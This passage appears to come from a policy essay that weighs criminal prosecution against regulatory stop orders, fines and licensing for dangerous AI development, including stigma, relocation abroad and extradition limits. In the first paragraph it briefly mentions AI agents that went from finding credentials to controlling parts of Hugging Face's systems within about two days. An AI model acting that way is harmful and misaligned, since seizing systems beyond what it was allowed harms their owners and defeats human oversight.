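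Criminal trials are also slow. The agents went from finding credentials to controlling parts of Hugging Face's systems in about two days, whereas a complicated corporate prosecution can take years. A stop order works better in an emergency, and the threat of prison makes people more likely to obey it.

The lower burden of proof also helps regulators when experts disagree about the risk. Regulators will sometimes halt safe projects as a result, but a halt is easier to undo than a prison sentence.

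A conviction carries a stigma that a fine does not. Customers, investors and future employees may avoid a company convicted of endangering lives. Managers who ignored a failed safety test would deserve that condemnation, but the university team would not. If prosecutors used the same offense for both, people might stop taking convictions seriously. Fear of a criminal record could also keep careful researchers away from dangerous models, leaving the work to less careful people.

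Companies might respond to any of these rules by moving abroad, although the biggest developers need American customers, investors and engineers. A power to block releases would cover every model sold in the United States, wherever the company trained it. But a company might avoid a licensing offense limited to American data centers by renting computers in another country.

Congress could apply the offense to Americans everywhere, as it does with nuclear weapons. But countries generally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, and many may decide not to ban large training runs. The threat of prison could encourage some researchers to leave, while the government can still collect a fine from whatever their employer earns in the United States. Neither a fine nor a criminal charge is likely to have much effect on a foreign developer that has no American business and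 publishes its weights online, unless its own government cooperates.
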